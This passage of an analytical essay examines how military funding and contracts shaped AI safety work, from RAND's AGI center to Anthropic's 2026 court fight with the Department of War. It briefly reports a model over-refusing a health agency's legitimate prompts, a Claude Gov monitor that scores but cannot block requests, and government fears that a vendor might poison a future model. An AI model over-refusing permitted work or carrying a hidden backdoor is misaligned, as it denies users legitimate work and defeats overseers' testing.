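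RAND has also funded opposing views on the AI race. The 2025 papers it commissioned with Perry World House debate whether the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous. The Air Force was less interested in a similar debate about Soviet missiles.

Military money is a much smaller share of RAND's income than it was in the 1950s, when the Air Force was its main funder. The figures below, from RAND's *How We're Funded*, cover the 2025 financial year and exclude subcontracts and research that RAND began itself.

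| Source | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of War and other national-security agencies | $82.1 million | 17% |
| Health and Human Services | $72.6 million | 15% |
| Contributions | $59.2 million | 13% |
| Homeland Security | $58.3 million | 12% |
| Air Force | $55.7 million | 12% |
| Army | $47.1 million | 10% |
| Foundations | $32.2 million | 7% |
| All others | $62.5 million | 13% |
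| **Total** | **$469.7 million** | |

The Air Force, the Army and the Secretary of War's category together supplied about 39 percent. The NSA, DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office each commissioned at least $100,000 of work, though the list does not show whether any of it concerned AGI.

The AGI center is funded differently. RAND says it chooses the center's projects itself and pays for them from operating income and philanthropic gifts, and that donors have no influence over the findings. The RAND division that houses the center lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Good Ventures, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its supporters.

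Four gifts to RAND from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, total $28.5 million. The first was $5.5 million for Jason Matheny to spend as he chose, and he used it for a policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million. In May 2025 the funder gave $2.5 million more, some of it for a center on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. In September it promised $10 million over three years for Canary, a RAND effort to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, as Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reports.

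RAND's AGI work therefore resembles CSET's more than Wohlstetter's, and the Air Force could not stop an unwelcome AGI study just by refusing to fund it. But the Air Force could still threaten RAND's other contracts, as LeMay did over Polaris, and some of the center's operating income presumably comes from government work. The donors fund RAND because they already think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so a study concluding that AGI was a distant distraction would disappoint them more than it would the Air Force.

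### The official language of 2025 and 2026

The administration has adopted some of the same language. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. The order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces, refers to a "race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. But it gave the work to the Energy Department and its laboratories. The mission's purpose was scientific discovery, whereas the commission had wanted a program to build AGI.

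On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order covered letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempted existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

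The order did not change any legal definition. "Super intelligence" covers whatever the law already called AI, although Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, but under the order a federal report may use "super intelligence" for a program that sorts tax forms. Readers will have to check which meaning an official intends before treating the word as evidence of a military project.

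The motive also seems to have been partly commercial. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Trump wanted to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that technology executives signed a separate accord, which Trump praised as a "morally binding" form of self-regulation. The document he posted carried the signatures of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and four other company leaders.

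Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had met at the White House five days earlier. Xi said AI should stay under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed on the term "super intelligence". Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue.

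Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, and Xi again called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 20 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than President Biden and Xi's 2024 commitment, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), so "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switched the system on.

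These statements are modest evidence against Aschenbrenner's pessimism about cooperation, since both governments now say they share a risk. They give no indication that either side has slowed its work. A safety channel could still be useful under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, because a government whose training run had failed could ask the other about it before retaliating.

### Evidence that research has changed

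Some of the change is only in the audience. Researchers can explain existing work to generals without changing what they study next. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and leading figure in AI safety, wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for the Aspen Strategy Group, which published it in a collection on defense. The paper starts from the steady growth in AI abilities that the international safety report had described for a general audience.

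Better evidence comes from people who have taken up new questions. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, now writes about escalation ladders. *America's Superintelligence Project* is the result of a year's work on how to protect a government AI program from spies. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses the early nuclear era as a guide to what defenses the country would need, and calls for a larger community to continue the work. The subject has also reached the companies, as OpenAI has published a paper on how general-purpose AI could affect the balance of power between states.

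These cases show that strategic research has grown alongside technical safety research, but not that it has replaced it. Nobody seems to have counted how many safety researchers have changed subjects. RAND's Canary project suggests that some technical work would be much the same whether it was called safety or strategic research, because a test for dangerous abilities gives the same result to a company as to a general. Research questions changed most clearly in June 2025, when the Commerce Department's testing center became CAISI and the commerce secretary changed its mission to include comparing American AI with that of foreign adversaries, so the change did not depend on an essay persuading its researchers.

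## Military contracts with AI companies, 2024–2025

OpenAI had already dropped its ban on military customers by June 2024, when Aschenbrenner, a former employee, predicted that the government would work with AI companies as it does with large defense contractors. By July 2025, four American AI companies had agreements with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million each. Three of them, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, employed some of the best-known safety researchers.

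### Changes to the usage policies

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from using its models for "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the policy without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version still barred customers from harming people, with developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and also wanted to pursue some national-security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA.

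Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who belongs to a group that campaigns for control of robot weapons, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone left OpenAI free to support the operations around them. Using a model to schedule deliveries of artillery shells would have broken the old rule but arguably not the new one. But the old rule may have had little effect. OpenAI had declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce that rule, and American military staff already seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork.

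Eleven months later, on 4 December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defense technology company. The companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and software to protect American and allied troops from drones, according to the press release in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Stone and Jain reported for Reuters that the models would learn from Anduril's data on drone threats and operations. Shooting down a drone that is about to hit soldiers is one of the easier military uses to justify, but a system that detects, assesses and responds to such threats is at least close to a weapon. What the policy allowed therefore depended heavily on how OpenAI interpreted its wording.

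Anthropic kept its general policy but in June 2024 began making exceptions that let selected agencies use its Claude models for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military action. It kept its bans on disinformation, malicious hacking, and the design or use of weapons. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the exceptions at first covered only models at level 2 of the company's own safety scale. Safety staff therefore had some influence over this business from the start, because their assessments helped determine which models the exceptions covered.

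On 7 November 2024 Anthropic, the military software company Palantir and Amazon announced that American defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's data platform (Axios, *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, 2024). The system ran on Amazon computers approved for information classified up to "secret" (forum post, *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*).

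Around the same time, Meta opened its Llama models to defense users through contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Scale AI trained a version called Defense Llama to help plan military operations and analyze an enemy's weaknesses, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Llama is an open-weight model, so a contractor can alter it without involving Meta's safety staff.

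In February 2025 Google withdrew the promise not to build AI for weapons that it had made after the Project Maven protests.

### The agreements of up to $200 million

OpenAI signed first, announcing a pilot program with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) on 16 June 2025. OpenAI (2025) described the work as mostly administrative, such as improving health care for service members and making purchasing data easier to examine, with some cyber defense. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gave a broader purpose, which was to develop prototypes for national-security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains." Both descriptions may be accurate, since such agreements leave many tasks to be defined later. OpenAI said its usage policy would apply to all the tasks.

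On 14 July the office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as well. It wanted the four companies to help it build "agentic" systems, in which a model carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one (CDAO, 2025). It also said staff could already use commercial models inside several Pentagon platforms, including Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven.

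Kelly (2025) announced Google's agreement in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*. According to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*, Google offered its specialized chips, as well as systems that were cut off from the internet and could hold Top Secret data.

All four awards were "prototype other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that the department uses these to pay for research and prototypes without following all the rules of an ordinary contract. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found that the department committed more than $16 billion through such agreements in the 2024 financial year. If the four AI companies received their full $800 million over two years, they would average $400 million a year, or about 2.5 percent of the 2024 total.

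The $200 million advertised for each award was a limit on what the Department of Defense could spend, though many headlines treated it as a payment. The department committed far less at the start. Its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 for each July award, 1 percent of the advertised value, and OpenAI's June award began with the same sum. In the contract database HigherGov, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* showed $2.0 million committed to Anthropic in August 2025. *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* still showed only $2.0 million committed to OpenAI at the end of March 2026, although the agreement now ran to June 2027.

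### How much Anthropic depended on the money

Anthropic had revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. Two years contain eight quarters, so if the department spent an amount *C* evenly, its share of a quarter's revenue *R* would be

(*C*/8) / *R*

| Spending over two years | Per quarter | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
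|---|---|---|---|
| The full $200 million | $25 million | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| The $2 million committed at the start | $0.25 million | 0.018% | 0.0015% |

The 2026 column is hypothetical, because by then Anthropic and the department had fallen out over contract terms. The calculation also leaves out what agencies paid for Claude through Palantir, Amazon and other contractors, which could be considerably more. Anthropic could still have lost the whole agreement without much financial harm, whereas early RAND got most of its income from the Air Force and could hardly have survived without that money.

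Some government business brought in almost no revenue. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for federal agencies, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA (2025)). A company might accept such terms to win later sales or political goodwill. Anthropic also said in a public statement that, for national security reasons, it had given up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the maximum value of its military agreement.

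The Defense Department provided almost none of Anthropic's income, so it had little financial influence over the company's research. But shared beliefs may also shape research. RAND's analysts shared the Air Force's view of the Soviet Union without anyone ordering them to. Anthropic's leaders likewise thought democracies should lead in AI and arm themselves with it, and a company that believes this may look for ways to help a military customer even when the customer brings in little money.

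The department also needed the companies. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) notes that private industry mostly funds AI and builds it for civilian use, whereas the government funded earlier military technologies. Bowne, an American military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms. He found that they considered the department an attractive customer despite its purchasing rules, and that they preferred flexible, negotiable agreements. He recommended such agreements, and the 2025 awards took that form.

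### From the buyer to the safety researchers

A customer that commissions no safety research can still influence the researchers by asking for changes to the model, giving them secret information, helping write the rules for use, or taking part in testing. Much of the evidence on these points comes from Anthropic's later lawsuit against the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the company's earlier government work and treats most of the facts as undisputed.

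The department's influence on the model itself is well documented. Since March 2025, the department had used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic built these using "direct feedback" from its government customers and designed them to refuse fewer requests involving classified material, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). A model learns when to refuse partly through safety training, so a request for fewer refusals directly affects safety work.

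A request for looser filters can also be reasonable. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A filter that blocks a stranger's questions about a dangerous germ may also block questions from a public health official who studies it. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

It is less clear who at Anthropic did this work. AIChief's *Pentagon, Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals* describes a court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of government sales, about the security-cleared staff who worked on the company's models. Neither the declaration as reported nor the court's account shows whether these staff included anyone from the safety teams.

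Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after the department vetted it for 18 months. The clearance let the company support classified projects. An AI researcher who read secret reports on Chinese laboratories could be misled by them, as Ellsberg was by secret estimates of Soviet missiles, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic's safety researchers have chosen or changed a project because of classified intelligence.

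The best evidence of influence is how the usage rules were drafted. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company worked with the department on changes to its restrictions. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a plan to let military customers use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations with a person involved. They had previously used Claude only for tasks such as analyzing threats. The District Court records that by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and some collection of intelligence. Throughout, Anthropic did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would kill without human control.

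Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, and it could not directly see how the department used its models. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor gives each request a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The department had good reasons for this arrangement, since armed services do not want suppliers reading their secret work or interrupting operations. But it also deprived safety researchers of the feedback that makes a client useful. Anthropic may notice when a commercial customer gets around a safeguard, but it learns that Claude Gov has misread an intercepted message only if an official reports the mistake.

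Anthropic said that under the July agreement it would exchange performance data and "operational feedback" with the department, and use its "risk forecasting" to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI. The forecasting was the closest the agreement came to making the department a client for safety research, because officials could have asked for a forecast and changed their plans in response. Neither side has published such a forecast or described a decision based on one.

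OpenAI's arrangement was vaguer. Its national-security lead, Katrina Mulligan, told Breaking Defense and other outlets that CDAO was creating a framework to "develop and test solutions" using the company's expertise. That could mean reliability research or product trials. In a 2026 agreement, OpenAI kept "full discretion over our safety stack" (its own set of safeguards), so by then safety work had become a subject of negotiation between the company and the military.

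### Khlaaf and Myers West on lowered standards

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked with OpenAI researchers on a 2022 paper that warned about military use, told The Intercept that OpenAI's January 2024 policy change put legality ahead of safety. In a 2025 paper, she and Sarah Myers West argued more broadly that the tests AI safety researchers invented give the armed forces an excuse to accept systems that would fail the older tests for dangerous equipment.

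In traditional safety engineering, as Khlaaf and Myers West describe it, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from, say, a reactor. Regulators turn that decision into a numerical threshold, and the builder then writes a safety case to prove that this reactor, in this setting, meets it. AI companies often use the term "safety case" for something else. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, uses a safety case to help set a target, so the company both chooses the standard and tries to meet it. Other companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or giving an acceptable probability.

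For comparison, the paper lists the four safety integrity levels engineers use for protective systems. Each level limits how often a system may fail when needed. The last column below adds a standard calculation. If a system fails a trial with probability *p* and the trials are independent, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, an engineer needs enough flawless trials to bring that probability down to 5 percent.

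| Level | Highest permitted failure rate | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

The trials are useful only if they resemble real use. Khlaaf and Myers West note that aviation authorities certify a particular design for particular conditions and have no test for vehicles in general. A language model's score on puzzles or exam questions is likewise a poor guide to how well it would identify a target from garbled radio messages. They also warn that errors accumulate when one system feeds another. If software transcribes a message, translates it and identifies the speaker, each with 95 percent accuracy, all three steps will be right only about 86 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Their example is Israel's armed forces, which used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications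 in Gaza despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic.

Khlaaf applied this argument to the July agreements in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. She said proper testing usually takes much longer than the department had allowed, and the department had recently halved the office that oversees operational weapons testing. She doubted that any of the four companies' models would meet the usual standard for critical military work.

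Anthropic's publicity supports part of Khlaaf's case. The company told customers that Claude Gov had gone through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. Khlaaf would see that as the problem, because a test designed for every customer cannot establish that a model is fit for one military task. Anthropic also wrote that its safety testing and strict policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national-security work, so a general could reasonably think that somebody has tested Claude for his purposes.

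The best reply is that companies test a model for dangerous abilities to decide whether to release it, not to certify weapons. No careful safety researcher would claim that a low score makes a model fit to choose targets. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that such tests can be constructive when researchers approach them systematically.

Anthropic barred its military customer from two uses of Claude. One was lethal autonomous warfare, which the company refused to support because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for it. According to the District Court, its chief executive told the department that the limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and where they fail. The company said in its complaint that it had never tested Claude for either use. A traditional safety engineer would have made the same decision, since a system should not be approved for a particular use without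 evidence that it is fit for that use. AI safety research thus gave a supplier grounds to ask for a higher standard than its military customer wanted.

But the reply covers only the uses that Anthropic refused. The company permitted intelligence analysis, operational planning and eventually offensive hacking, and it has not published any test of Claude against a numerical threshold for any of these uses. A mistaken analysis can also get people killed if an officer acts on it.

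The claim that AI safety researchers caused the lower standards is harder to support. The department gave xAI the same $200 million limit within days of xAI's Grok model praising Adolf Hitler, so it was evidently not choosing suppliers mainly for their safety record. It also decided on its own to cut the testing office. Officials who wanted to adopt AI quickly would probably have done so without help from safety researchers, although a supplier's reputation for careful testing made the decision easier to defend.

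## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, 2025–2026

In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. The two were discussing a new use of the model on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", which would leave the law as the only limit on their use.

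Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 2025 to March 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. The emails later became evidence in a lawsuit, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted them in her August 2026 ruling.

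### Anthropic's reasons for the two limits

Amodei's argument about weapons rested on Claude's unreliability. His technical objection to surveillance was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the official using it intended. His legal objection was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that, in Anthropic's view, existing law "was not written to address". A promise to obey the law gives no protection against a practice that legislators never considered, so the legal objection was to the clause itself.

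A more reliable model would weaken the case against autonomous weapons, but a more capable one would strengthen the case against mass surveillance by making it easier. Anthropic's objection was partly technical and partly moral. It said that dropping the limits on these uses would contradict its "deeply held values", a reason that better engineering could not remove.

Nobody, including Anthropic, had settled the technical part of the dispute with a test. The department and its cloud suppliers tested each new Claude model with prompts that imitated real tasks before installing it, but Lin's ruling mentions no test of Claude as an autonomous weapon.

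### The deadline of 27 February

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. A heading in his memorandum read "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The order extended to all suppliers the demand that the department had already made of Anthropic.

Around the same time, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and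 Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military supply, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military needed it.

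Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared a far wider ban, under which no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

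Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. No American company had received that designation before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Two supply chain laws

Anthropic had to bring two cases because, as Lawfare explains, the department had invoked two laws. Congress enacted the older one, section 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to compromise the department's classified networks (Lawfare). The other is section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both require the department to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but they define the risk differently, as the table shows.

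| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest description of the act | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National-security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal district court in California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
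| Outcome in 2026 | Designation set aside on 27 August | Exclusion upheld on 25 September |

### The California ruling

Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but Lin found undisputed evidence that it could not. Once the department installs a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the model does not change on its own. The only way to update it is to train a replacement, and the department tests the replacement before deciding whether to install it.

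The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do the same. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. In her view, Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and publicly explained why it rejected the department's terms.

The process also had serious defects. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating the contract. Lin found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a milder measure. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

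Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She left the department free to choose its suppliers and to end its contracts by lawful means. The ruling protects a supplier that insists on safety limits from punishment beyond the loss of the customer's business, but it does not require any military customer to accept those limits.

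### The D.C. Circuit ruling

A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under section 4713. He read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and it had more than once refused a government user's request. Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

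He also answered the point that an installed model cannot change. The department would need newer versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a better argument than Michael's original one. The maker cannot interfere with a frozen model, but the model soon becomes outdated, so the department depends on what the maker does in the next round of training.

Testing a model before installation reduces that risk but does not remove it. The TrojAI program's findings on hidden behavior provide some technical support for the fear of a poisoned model, but that fear applies to every company that trains models.

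Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). She reasoned that because Section 4713 lists "manipulate" alongside acts such as sabotage, it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive conduct, and she did not think Congress had meant it for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she found that Anthropic *did* fit the definition, which is evidently an error, since she dissented because she thought it did not.) Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

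The two rulings interpret different laws, and both interpretations can be correct. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Openly insisting on a contract term does not make a company an adversary trying to subvert a system, but it can still be part of a risk under section 4713 as the majority reads it.

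On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive.

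### Was it the contract or the criticism?

The courts disagreed more directly about why the department had acted, although they reasoned from the same two years without conflict. Lin noted that Anthropic's limits had been in place throughout that period, so the limits alone could not explain the punishment. In her view, the change was Anthropic's public criticism of the department.

Katsas noted that Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety all that time without trouble, so its advocacy could not explain the punishment either. In his view, the difference was that Anthropic had now refused a term the department considered essential. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of his opinion.

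The timing does not show whether the refusal or the criticism was the cause, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Michael's memorandum cites both. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and later that the company had used the negotiations for "public relations" and become increasingly hostile in the press. Hegseth's threat supports Katsas's view, because Hegseth made it two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the contract clause. But the press had been covering the dispute for weeks by then.

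The scale of the response supports Lin. If the department had only wanted a supplier that set no limits, it could have bought from one, and banning a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic does nothing to protect a military system. The department probably acted because of the contract, but the criticism helps explain why its response was so harsh. Katsas also reviewed a narrower measure than Lin did, because his case did not include the government-wide ban.

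### Pressure through other customers

Anthropic could afford to lose its agreement with the department, which was worth at most $100 million a year. But it told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

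Hegseth's wider ban could have this effect even though it had no legal basis. Suppose that a contractor earns *M* a year from the military and gains *S* a year by using Claude instead of the next best model. If it thinks there is a probability *r* that keeping Claude will cost it its military business, it does better to drop Claude whenever

*r* × *M* > *S*

With invented figures of $1 billion for *M* and $5 million for *S*, any probability above 0.5 percent is enough. The risk was real because, as Lin pointed out, the department could enforce the ban quietly by denying a disobedient contractor its next contract.

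The damage may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it heard the case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges cited Amodei's statement that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the department's AI supply during a war.

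Anthropic's revenue kept growing into the third quarter of 2026, while that exclusion remained in force. On 26 March, Lin had blocked the wider ban on all commercial activity, so the growth does not show what would have happened if that ban had remained.

After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that follows this advice may drop Claude even from work the exclusion does not cover.

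The Air Force had no comparable power over early RAND. General LeMay could threaten to cancel RAND's contract, but RAND had few other customers he could scare away. Anthropic had many commercial customers, so the Department of War could also hurt it by driving them away.

### Continued interest in Mythos

The government kept talking to Anthropic throughout. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced that it would use its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials for what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks.

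The District Court also cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, although the Department of War, which includes the NSA, had told the courts that it could not trust Anthropic's software.

Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The inference is reasonable, but officials might have feared sabotage in combat and still accepted Mythos for examining software. If Mythos refuses to examine a program, an analyst can try another tool, whereas a refusal during a battle could get people killed. That reasoning would have supported excluding Claude only from combat systems, however, and Trump had ordered every agency to stop using everything Anthropic made.

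### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The department's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but cannot remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In an AFPI statement, he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Another company might use such a veto to obstruct a war that its executives opposed.

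The term "mass surveillance" also poses a practical problem, because it has no sharp boundary and an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier to interpret it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even an offer of exceptions by telephone would worry a commander.

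Anthropic's best argument is that a government's authority to decide how a model is used does not give it knowledge of what the model can do. An elected government may decide to fight a war, but that decision does not make a language model able to tell a soldier from a farmer. The maker has seen the model fail in other settings and may know that it is unfit for the customer's intended use. Similarly, an engine maker that knows its engine fails in extreme cold should tell its customers, and that warning would not be a veto over winter campaigns.

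But knowledge of this kind mainly justifies a warning. A customer can hear the warning and still accept the risk, as armies often do with untried equipment. To justify a refusal, Anthropic also needed to argue that it would share responsibility for the deaths or the spying, as Google's employees had argued about their company over Project Maven.

The department's authority has a limit too. It justifies buying from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to make easier, and perhaps keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, but not trying to deprive Anthropic of customers who have nothing to do with war.

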